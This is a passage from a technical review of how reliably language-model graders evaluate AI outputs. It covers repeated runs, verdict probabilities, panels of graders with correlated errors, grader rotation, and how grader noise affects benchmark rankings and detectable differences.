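*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* seems to contradict this. Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of about 1,700 questions in RewardBench 2, a test set in which one answer is known to be best. The grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 1.0. It picked the best answer 71.7% of the time with one run per answer and 81.5% of the time with the average of eight runs.

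Much of this gain depends on how ties were counted. A question counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than every other answer. With whole-number scores, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie on a single run. Averages of eight scores can take many more values, so only 4.5% still did. If each tie had counted as half correct, as if a coin toss had decided between the best answer and one rival, accuracy would have been 81.9% with one run and 83.8% with eight, a gain of about two points instead of ten.

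Averaging still did better than a coin toss would have. It resolved ties on a net 15.9% of questions and raised accuracy by 9.8 points, which is about 62% of the resolved ties, compared with the 50% expected from chance. Averages can do this because they can keep information that a majority vote discards. Suppose a grader gives one answer an 8 on 40% of runs and another answer an 8 on 20%, and otherwise gives each a 7. Most single comparisons are ties, so a majority vote would also declare a tie. But the average scores are 7.4 and 7.2, which reflect the grader's slight tendency to score the first answer higher. The ceiling on voting therefore doesn't apply to averaged scores.

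The smaller GPT models gained more, with the mini version improving by 14.4 points and the nano version by 19.1. About 70% of the improvement came from the first three runs. Single-run accuracy was about the same at every temperature, but eight runs added only 4.6 points at temperature zero, compared with 9.8 at 1.0. A low temperature makes the runs more alike, so averaging them breaks fewer ties. Developers who can run the grader only once have good reason to set the temperature to zero, but those who average several runs may do better with a higher one.

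The same experiment separates the effect of repetition from that of a clearer rubric. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the prompt saying what mattered for each type of question, such as correct reasoning in mathematics. The spread of repeated scores barely changed, at 0.31 points compared with 0.32, but accuracy with eight runs rose by another 2.1 points. So the added criterion helped the grader recognise better answers without making its scores more consistent.

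Voting also improves accuracy on individual rubric checks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the votes of each of six graders with human labels on AI agents' research reports and records of their coding sessions. The reports averaged about 7,100 tokens, while the coding records averaged about 49,400 and included failed attempts and later repairs. Accuracy rose modestly on the reports and more on the coding records, with most of the gain in both cases coming within three to five votes.

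The larger gain on coding records suggests that some errors there were chance oversights in a long text, which other runs would not repeat. Peng and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors that a grader makes consistently. Two common ones were accepting partial evidence as though it met the whole requirement and demanding something that isn't in the rubric. If a grader misreads a requirement the same way on every run, a majority vote across those runs will repeat the error.

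Having the grader choose among its runs instead of counting votes has a similar limit. In *RTLC* (2026), a grader produces several candidate verdicts, then critiques them to reach a final one. Using more than ten candidates adds very little accuracy, which *RTLC* attributes to correlation between them. If every candidate contains the same mistake, the grader has no correct one to choose.

Sunkavalli's audit shows the difference between stable and accurate scores most clearly. Every grader's ENEM scores were dependable within two runs, and at temperature zero the cheaper graders reached a reliability of .90 to 1.00 with one. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, the best LLM grader's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained people:

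| Essay set | Best LLM grader's error (points) | Difference between two people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

These are root-mean-square figures, so they include the graders' severity, which was far from the human standard on most of the essays. Subtracting each grader's average severity on the ENEM essays narrowed but did not close the gap with human raters. That comparison is rough, because the ENEM essays have only one human score each and Sunkavalli had to use the benchmark from the English essays. Still, a school with a limited budget would probably gain more from having people mark ten essays and using those marks to correct the grader's severity than from running the grader ten times on every essay.

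### Using probabilities instead of repeated runs

A grader that gives its verdict immediately computes the probability of each possible verdict before it draws one. If the provider returns these probabilities, a developer can use them directly. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the calculation for a yes-or-no verdict:

probability of yes = total for "yes" tokens ÷ (total for "yes" tokens + total for "no" tokens)

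Each total includes every token that expresses the verdict, such as "Yes" and "YES". A result of 0.60 means that 60% of runs at temperature 1 would say yes, excluding runs that gave neither verdict. One call can therefore replace many sampled verdicts, since estimating the same figure from 100 of them would leave a standard error of about five percentage points.

For a numerical scale, the developer multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the average that unlimited runs would approach. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that the average keeps information that the most likely grade leaves out. Suppose a grader gives one answer a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40% probability, and gives another answer a 4 with 60% probability and a 2 with 40% probability. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.2.

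In tests, the average grade usually works better than the most likely grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found this consistently, whether graders scored answers one at a time, in pairs or in longer lists. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores calculated from the full set of probabilities usually did better than single grades, although the best score range varied between graders and datasets.

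The method is less helpful for graders that reason before giving a verdict. The reasoning usually leads the grader to favor one verdict strongly, so the probabilities of the possible verdicts are close to 0 or 1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that reasoning often concentrated the probabilities in this way, so the average grade was nearly the same as the most likely one. The probabilities after one chain of reasoning also don't show what verdict the grader would have reached after a different chain, so the developer still has to run the grader several times to average over that variation.

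Some newer models, known as typed decision models, return probabilities without generating text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight, most of them language models retrained to score a fixed set of options. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, so repeated sampling would have almost no occasion noise to remove.

The models were also biased. Lukassen and colleagues changed details that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers or an invented citation, and every model reacted wrongly in at least three of twelve tests. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not explain the whole drop. Repeating the calls would have reproduced nearly all of these verdicts.

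The probabilities are still useful for finding borderline cases. In most of the tests, the irrelevant change reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which often reversed confident verdicts too. A high probability also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. One model's verdicts had an average probability of 0.9, but only 67% of them were correct.

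Variation between repeated runs is a weak sign that a grader is wrong. Lail and Markham tested whether the spread of a grader's scores could identify its wrong choices. The spread scored about 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evidently, the grader's scores hardly varied on many of the choices it got wrong.

### Changing the order or wording between runs

On each run, a developer can change a detail of the prompt that shouldn't affect the grade. This removes the part of the error that depends on that detail, which repeating an identical prompt would leave in place.

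When a grader compares two answers, averaging its results over both orders cancels a preference for the first answer. Arbuzov points out that a preference for longer answers doesn't cancel, because it favours the same answer in both orders.

How much this helps depends on the grader. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the two answers in 1,120 pairs. The verdict failed to reverse with the order in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

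A developer would not have discovered this sensitivity to order by repeating identical prompts. It persisted when Feng and colleagues ran their full test ten times on two Qwen3 models, and the overall rate of order-related inconsistency varied between runs with a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points. Individual verdicts could have changed more often than that suggests, because the rate is an average over thousands of pairs.

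Newer LLM graders are much less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, beyond those that changed on an identical rerun. Swapping changed an extra 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for the original GPT-4o, but at most 6 in 100 for the five graders from 2026. Order still affected all the typed decision models. Averaging their probabilities over both orders removed the position bias by design and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Correcting a real bias can do little for accuracy when most errors have other causes.

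Varying the prompt's wording averages out a grader's reactions to particular phrasings. This helps more than repeating the same prompt if those reactions are large, as they seem to have been for Yagubyan's two small graders. In Messing's safety audit, however, ten paraphrases could have removed most of the 4% of variance that came from reactions to wording, but none of the 44% that came from lasting disagreements among graders.

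In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between nine graders' errors barely changed with different wording, a reversed order of labels, a request for reasoning or a different temperature. This is indirect evidence about repeated runs of one grader, since it concerns errors that different models share. But if new wording doesn't make the errors of nine different models less alike, it is unlikely to do much to vary the errors across ten runs of the same one.

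## What a panel of different graders adds

A panel of different graders can reduce level noise and stable pattern noise, which repeated runs of one grader don't reduce. It can't remove errors that all its members make, and language models make many of the same errors. In the best-known test, nine graders provided about as much information as two independent ones. Panels usually outperform their average member but seldom outperform their best member by much.

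### What averaging over graders removes

Severity and preferences differ between graders, so they partly cancel when a developer averages several graders' scores. For a single answer, the equation that splits squared error into bias and noise becomes:

members' average squared error = panel's squared error + variance of the members' scores

Suppose the right score is 8 and three graders give 5, 7 and 9. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, an average of 3.67. The panel's score is their mean, 7, so its squared error is only 1. The difference, 2.67, is the variance of the three scores. A panel's squared error is always lower than its members' average by this variance, so it is never larger than that average. If all three graders had given a 5, the variance would have been zero and the panel would have been as wrong as each of them.

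In the earlier worked example, level, stable pattern and occasion noise had variances of 0.36, 0.49 and 0.25 squared points. Suppose the graders also share an error that varies from answer to answer with a variance of 0.64. The typical errors, in points, are then:

| Calls per answer | Graders' own noise | Noise and shared error together |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, once | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| One grader, five times | 0.95 | 1.24 |
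| Five graders, once each | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited graders | 0 | 0.80 |

With five calls, the panel removes more than half of the noise, while repeated sampling of one grader removes about a tenth. But no panel of these graders, however large, gets the total error below 0.80 points.

### The effective number of votes

The formula that limited repeated guesses from one person also applies to panels. If each grader's errors have variance *s*² and any two graders' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *k* graders has an error variance of:

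*s*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *k*]

However many graders there are, this can't fall below *ρs*². An average of *n* independent graders would have a variance of *s*² ÷ *n*, so setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the number of independent graders that would do as well:

effective number of votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent graders. An unlimited number of such graders would be equivalent to 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.56, independent graders.

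The result comes from research on human experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". In 1978, the psychologist Robin Hogarth had published a formula for how well a group's average forecast correlates with the truth, and Broomell and Budescu noted in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) that the two results are essentially the same. Hogarth's formula implies that an expert who lowers the average correlation among a panel's members can add more than a better expert who agrees with everyone else.

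Human experts' judgments can also be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu cite an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine staff who forecast the magazine's advertising pages, and correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Some of this correlation is harmless, because two experts who are both right also agree. The rest comes from experts looking at the same data and having similar training. Language models that learned from much of the same text can make the same errors for similar reasons.

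Shared errors also make a panel look better than it is. Arbuzov considers twelve evaluators whose lasting biases correlate at 0.9 but whose occasion noise is independent. Averaging their judgments cuts the noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces the bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The average would barely change if they judged again, yet it would be almost as biased as a single evaluator's judgment.

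### Nine graders worth about two

Guneet Kohli of Apple measured these quantities in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In two, MNLI and SNLI, the grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

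The 0.391 in the example above is the average correlation between two graders' errors on MNLI. All nine graders were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent graders with the same average accuracy, 67.5%, would all have been right on about 30 items and all wrong on fewer than one.

Kohli also simulated how well a majority vote would have done if the graders' errors were independent. The simulation drew each grader's label separately, based on how often that grader confused one label with another on items where people disagreed to a similar degree. Kohli then repeated the whole test on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two chatbot replies.

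| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a panel of independent voters would have been. The best single grader was more accurate than the panel on SNLI and AlphaNLI, and 0.2 points (two items) less accurate on MNLI.

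Choosing models from different companies helped very little. On MNLI, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues also found that juries of mixed model families were less accurate than they would be if their models' errors were independent.

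More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting each grader by its accuracy, and also tried Dawid–Skene, a statistical method that infers each grader's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Removing a grader sometimes worked better. Six of the nine graders lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

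### Whether the labels exaggerate the problem

These figures depend on treating the human majority as correct, even though people often disagreed about the items. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If people split 45 to 40 on an item and all nine models pick the second most popular label, the calculation counts nine shared errors, although the models' reading may be just as good. This probably inflates the correlation. Of the 51 items that every grader got wrong, 36 came from the third of items that divided people most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the people.

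Disputed labels can't be the whole explanation. On the 179 clearer items, the nine graders' effective number of votes was still only 2.67. The effective number was lower on RewardBench, which has definite right answers, than on any of the inference datasets.

Kohli also estimated the effective number for people, at 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. This comparison favours people in two ways. Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten of the 100 labels for each item, so it had one more member than the panel of models. For nine people, the formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. More importantly, the right answer is defined as the label people chose most often, so people can't all be wrong about an item, whereas all nine models can. People's errors may well be less correlated than models' errors, but this method would tend to show that even if they weren't.

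A September 2026 follow-up, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), compared the share of graders choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, which avoids having to pick one correct label. Estimating the human shares from *m* randomly drawn human labels per item gives an expected squared error proportional to 1 ÷ *m*, so a panel's error can be converted into the number of people whose labels would give the same expected error. On the same three sources, 32 graders were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The projected values for an unlimited number of similar graders were only slightly higher, at 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

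By Kohli's measure, the 32 graders were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than the original nine graders were worth. So the effective number of votes depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate, but it is small on both measures. All this evidence comes from short tasks in which graders pick from two or three options. Errors could be less correlated when graders mark long essays or computer code.

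### The evidence in favour of panels

Replacing one grader with a panel became popular after Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, tested a panel of three small models of the time, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The graders decided whether answers to three sets of factual questions contained the reference answer. The panel's majority vote agreed with human annotators better than GPT-4 did on all three, and cost less than a seventh as much.

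GPT-4 was a weak baseline for this task. On the first set, its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.627, lower than any panel member's. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. The study mainly compared the panel with GPT-4, not with the average single grader as Kohli describes, but it also lists each member's results, so readers can compare the panel with its members.

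Messing tested a panel on the 50 AI responses that nine people had judged for favouring one country over another. Three graders judged them under 45 combinations of grader, prompt and temperature. A single combination matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over graders and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, which was better than 73% of the single combinations did. This is modest evidence, because the improvement amounts to about two of the 50 responses.

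The studies seem to disagree about panels mainly because they compare them with different things. The average for a single grader on MNLI and on the three question sets below comes from the members' published results:

| Test | Average single grader | Best single grader | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy (Kohli) | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Natural Questions, kappa (Verga and colleagues) | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
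| TriviaQA, kappa (Verga and colleagues) | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, kappa (Verga and colleagues) | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Favouring a country, agreement (Messing) | 76.3% | 84% | 80% |

The panel beat the average grader every time and scored close to the best one, sometimes slightly higher and sometimes lower. Its gain over the average is small because the graders' errors are correlated, and often too small to beat the best grader because the graders differ in skill. Rao and Callison-Burch also found, with newer models, that the median of several graders' verdicts never clearly beat the most accurate single grader on any of seven collections of texts, even when they used more capable models.

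A developer can identify the best grader only by checking its grades against correct ones. The best grader also changes with the task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI. The 84% in the last row is partly due to luck, because it is the highest of 45 results on only 50 responses. A panel is therefore most useful to someone who has no correct grades and would otherwise have to guess which grader to use. Someone who has a few hundred correct grades may do better to use them to choose one good grader.

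Correct grades can also help in choosing a panel. Li and colleagues compared every panel of five or seven graders drawn from 32. The most accurate individual graders never formed the most accurate panel. Replacing one or two of them raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, depending on the dataset and panel size. When the search also favoured variety, the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own, as Hogarth's result would suggest. Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

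The choice of members also affects which models a panel favours. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that graders from all four families it tested preferred answers by models from their own family. A panel with two graders from one company may therefore give that company's models an advantage.

One malfunctioning grader can also distort a panel's simple average. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, proves that a single corrupted grader can bias an average without limit, and proposes more robust ways to combine scores. A fixed scale limits the bias, but it can still be large. If four graders give an answer 7 out of 10 and a fifth returns zero for everything, the average falls to 5.6, while the median stays at 7.

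### Rotating graders instead of using all of them

A panel of five graders normally needs five times as many calls as one grader. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rotating the graders. The first grader marks the first question, the second marks the second, and so on, returning to the first after the fifth question. Each answer still needs only one call. Because every grader marks the same number of answers, the lenient and severe graders offset each other in the average.

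Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and grade one another's answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answers of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 5.99, Llama 3.3 70B gave them 8.39, and the average over all five graders was 7.13. Based on the study's variance estimates, using one randomly chosen grader would give Qwen's benchmark score a standard deviation of about 0.99 points. Rotating the graders across the questions would reduce it to about 0.20 with the same 80 calls.

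Rotation also cancels a grader's lasting preference for particular models. As a grader, Qwen 2.5 7B scored its own answers 8.02, level with the best of the five, although the full panel placed them last. The researchers repeatedly drew samples with five calls per question and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Method | Samples with a different top model |
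|---|---|
| One grader for everything | 51% |
| A random grader for each call | 33% |
| All five graders on one answer per question | 27% |
| Rotation, with five answers per question | 20% |

Rotation did better than having all five graders mark the same answer because it spread the calls over five separate answers to each question, which also averages out variation in the tested model's writing. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, one grader ranked a different model first in 20% of samples, while all three methods that used several graders ranked the same model first every time.

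The method works for averages over many answers but would be a poor way to mark individual ones. If a school rotated the 12 graders from the essay audit, two equally good essays could receive marks more than 200 points apart because one went to the most lenient grader and the other to the harshest. Zhu and colleagues also define a grader's bias as its distance from the panel's average, so if all five graders overrate long answers, rotation doesn't correct the error.

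These results are consistent with Kohli's. CyclicJudge removes differences between graders, while Kohli measured errors that graders share, and both are large. A panel can therefore make a benchmark score far less dependent on the choice of grader but only slightly more correct.

### Errors that look like agreement

A panel's unanimous verdict can be less reliable than people often assume. On MNLI, Kohli's nine graders all chose the same label for 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the graders had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than those on which the graders disagreed, 37% of which were wrong.

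Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied such errors in a panel that approves factual claims without looking anything up. They made true claims false by changing a number or a name, then asked three small models whether each claim was factual. To avoid testing the graders on impossible cases, they counted only falsehoods that GPT-4o could detect. The three graders unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with changed numbers and 3.1% of those with changed names, about 3 and 18 times the rates that independent errors would produce.

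A common safeguard is to send a claim for further checking when the graders disagree. In Zhou and Lin's tests on claims with changed numbers, checking the disputed claims against trusted references cut the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to 20.1%. The panel had unanimously accepted all the remaining false claims, so none of them were sent for checking. A panel of larger models had the same weakness, unanimously accepting 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the panel of small models.

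Giving the graders trusted references worked much better. The three small models no longer unanimously accepted any of the altered claims or any of the 190 scientific ones. But references help only with errors that a comparison can reveal. On claims that contradicted themselves, the panel accepted 13.8% of the false ones with references and 1.3% without them.

A noise audit, like a check for disagreement, misses errors that all the graders share. A shared error goes into the item term of the variance model and makes the panel look more reliable, as it did with the simulated graders that all preferred longer answers.

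The five graders from the start of this section have a shared error variance of 0.64. If the answers' true quality has a variance of 1.36 and is unrelated to that error, the audit would find an item variance of 2.00, the sum of the two. The five graders' combined pattern and occasion noise is (0.49 + 0.25) ÷ 5, or 0.148, so the generalizability coefficient would be 2.00 ÷ 2.148, or 0.93. But the panel's scores would correlate with true quality at only √(1.36 ÷ 2.148), or 0.80. If the graders shared no error, that correlation would be 0.95. Adding more graders or runs to the audit wouldn't separate true quality from shared error, because the data contain only their sum.

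Telling the two apart requires an independent reference standard. Auditors with a limited budget for human checking tend to spend it on the disputed verdicts, but they should also check a random sample of the unanimous ones. The sample can be small. If 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as on MNLI, checking 50 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

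## What grader noise does to rankings, pass marks and evaluation budgets

When a grader changes its verdict on a few answers between runs, the average over hundreds of answers barely moves. But those changes can still alter a decision that depends on a single verdict, a pass mark, or a narrow gap between two models. Repeating the run is rarely the best use of extra calls, because adding new questions or different graders usually reduces the error more.

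### From verdicts to decisions

Suppose a model takes a safety test of 100 items and passes 97 of them on every run. The grader independently fails each of the other three replies on 20% of runs. The pass rate averages 99.4%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.7 percentage points. But if any failure blocks release, the model clears the test on 51% of runs (0.8³), so two runs of the same test lead to opposite decisions about half the time.

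Noise in a benchmark average is similarly small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main grader in Ayyagari's study, disagreed with itself on 4.94% of pairs of runs on Arena-Hard. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the flip rate is twice the average variance of a verdict, so over *n* questions:

standard deviation of the win rate between runs = √(flip rate ÷ 2*n*)

With 500 questions, grader noise alone gives a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. The choice of questions matters more. If the 500 questions are a sample of all those the benchmark could have included, the win rate of a model that wins half its comparisons has a total standard error of 2.24 points. A perfectly repeatable grader would reduce that only to 2.12.

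Near a pass mark, though, even moderate noise can change the result. The graders in Sunkavalli's essay audit had occasion noise of 43 points out of 1,000. If a grader's average mark for an essay is 20 points above the pass mark, the essay fails on about 32% of runs, assuming a normal distribution.

A grader's severity can matter even more. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the ten models in Ayyagari's study an average of 9.58 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64. With a pass mark of 8.5, a typical model would pass under one grader and fail under the other, however many questions the test had.

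### How stable rankings are

Ayyagari had each grader rank the ten models ten times. With Gemini as the grader, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same on every run of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. No model switched between beating the reference answers overall and losing to them.

Ayyagari then tested whether the order of neighbouring models meant anything. The test simulated each leaderboard 20,000 times, redrawing the questions at random and using one randomly chosen run for each. If the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the simulations, Ayyagari counted the two as indistinguishable. Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs:

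| Benchmark and grader | Indistinguishable pairs: only questions vary | Only runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

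Run-to-run variance alone leaves up to four pairs of models too close to separate, but nearly all of those pairs would be too close anyway because the number of questions is limited. When run-to-run variance is added to the variation in questions, at most one more pair becomes too close to separate. The counts also depend on which models are compared, since models that differ more in ability are easier to separate.

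In one of the blurred pairs, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. The formula above gives each win rate a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.81 points. With that much noise, a 0.3-point gap should reverse on about 36% of runs. With Gemini as the grader, it reversed on four runs out of ten.

The noisier graders' top groups often changed from one run to the next. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable top group either. Haiku changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but its top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

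Changing the grader can alter a ranking more than rerunning the same one. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 18% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, compared with about 2% on AlpacaEval 2. Some of the Arena-Hard disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of answers, since graders may differ in how they mark unfinished ones.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that people might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held on all ten of Gemini's runs, but the Claude graders overturned four of those. In one of the four, only the Gemini grader ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. It may prefer its own answers, or this may be another effect of the length limit.

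The standard was strict because a single contrary run counted as a failure. If the majority of each grader's runs decides instead, 10 of the 15 orderings hold. Ayyagari chose the orderings rather than sampling them from published papers, so the results don't show how many published comparisons would fail.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Anand turned the variance components from the benchmark audit into a minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems' scores that noise alone would rarely produce:

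minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

The 2 accounts for error in both systems' scores, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. With one grader, one run and 30 MT-Bench questions, the relative error variance is about 0.051 squared points, so the formula gives 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale. A real difference of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, so detecting it reliably would take a more precise evaluation.

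At each benchmark's usual number of questions, the minimum is 0.41 points for AlpacaEval 2, 0.54 for MT-Bench, 0.61 for Arena-Hard and 1.24 for Anand's own selected set. The selected set's scores are also more spread out, and relative to the spread in scores, its minimum with 30 questions is smaller than MT-Bench's. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found something similar in model training, where the ratio of spread to noise was a better predictor than noise alone of whether small models' rankings would hold for larger ones.

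Anand compared these figures with improvements claimed in published papers. The median of 60 claimed improvements was 0.28 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale, below the minimum for every benchmark. Most of the 60 used tests that Anand had not measured, so the closest comparison is with the 17 claims about MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below MT-Bench's minimum of 0.54.

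An improvement below the minimum may still be real, but a single comparison can't show that it is. The minimum also depends on the claim being made. Anand's figures treat the grader as one of nine that could have been used, including a deliberately weak one. If a paper claims only that one system scores higher *with this grader*, the grader's lasting bias toward some systems no longer counts as error. With Anand's variance components, the MT-Bench minimum then falls to about 0.25 points, still above the median claimed improvement of 0.17.

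Papers that report win rates have a similar problem. The median of 53 claimed improvements was 7.0 percentage points, but the smallest improvement detectable with one grader and 500 questions was 10.1 points. Of the 53, 37 were too small to detect with the usual number of questions.

Many careful researchers calculate error bars by resampling the questions, which ignores differences between graders. Anand found that this understates the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

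In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) show that a small advantage can disappear when researchers vary the evaluation. They compared a question-answering system made of five cooperating agents with a simpler one on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, generating each system's answers three times. The five-agent system led on correctness by 0.060 points when the grader could see a record of its work, but trailed by 0.010 when the grader saw only the answers. It trailed by 0.118 when a different language model generated the answers.

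Its advantage in completeness was more certain, at 0.226 points on a 0-to-2 scale, with a 95% interval from 0.115 to 0.344. Human raters, who did not know which system wrote each answer, also found its answers more complete.

### What published papers disclose

Anand's literature search found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand sampled 320 of them and had a language model record what each one disclosed. The rates below cover the 227 papers that used a grader to compare systems:

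| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model was the grader | 91% |
| The number of questions | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| The grader's exact version | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation ran more than once | 20% |
| How it controlled the order of the answers | 16% |

A person who checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers found that 17% mentioned repetition, close to the model's 20%. Even that may be too high, since it includes papers that ran each comparison twice only to swap the order of the answers. But some researchers may have repeated their evaluations without saying so.

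### What to buy with a fixed number of calls

Someone comparing two systems can use extra calls to add questions, graders or runs. In Anand's formula, extra runs reduce only the residual term. Extra questions reduce that term equally and also average out differences in how well each system does on particular questions. So if good new questions are available, repeating the old ones is never the better choice for comparing two systems.

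Anand's variance components for MT-Bench give these results for 120 calls per system:

| Use of 120 calls | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 30 questions, one grader, four runs | 0.61 points |
| 120 questions, one grader, one run | 0.52 |
| 30 questions, four graders, one run | 0.39 |

The best split in Anand's search was also 30 questions and four graders. With 360 calls it was 60 questions and six graders, and with 1,080 calls it was 108 questions and ten graders. The best split never included a second run.

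Messing found similarly diminishing returns when estimating the share of safe replies. Compared with one grader scoring 141 replies once with one prompt, three graders with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using the same three graders with five prompts and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the single-grader setup but cut the error by only another 3%. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between the replies and from having only three graders, and more runs can't reduce either.

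If the budget can't grow, grading fewer replies with more graders would still cut the standard error by 9%. These projections, from the April 2026 version of Messing's paper, don't account for the possibility that other graders are stricter or more lenient than these three.

How much extra graders help depends on the scoring method. In Messing's study of political answers, using one grader instead of three would increase the variance of the average by 23% for ratings from 1 to 5, and by 101% for choices between two answers. The graders differed widely in which answer they chose, partly because they tended to pick the second one.

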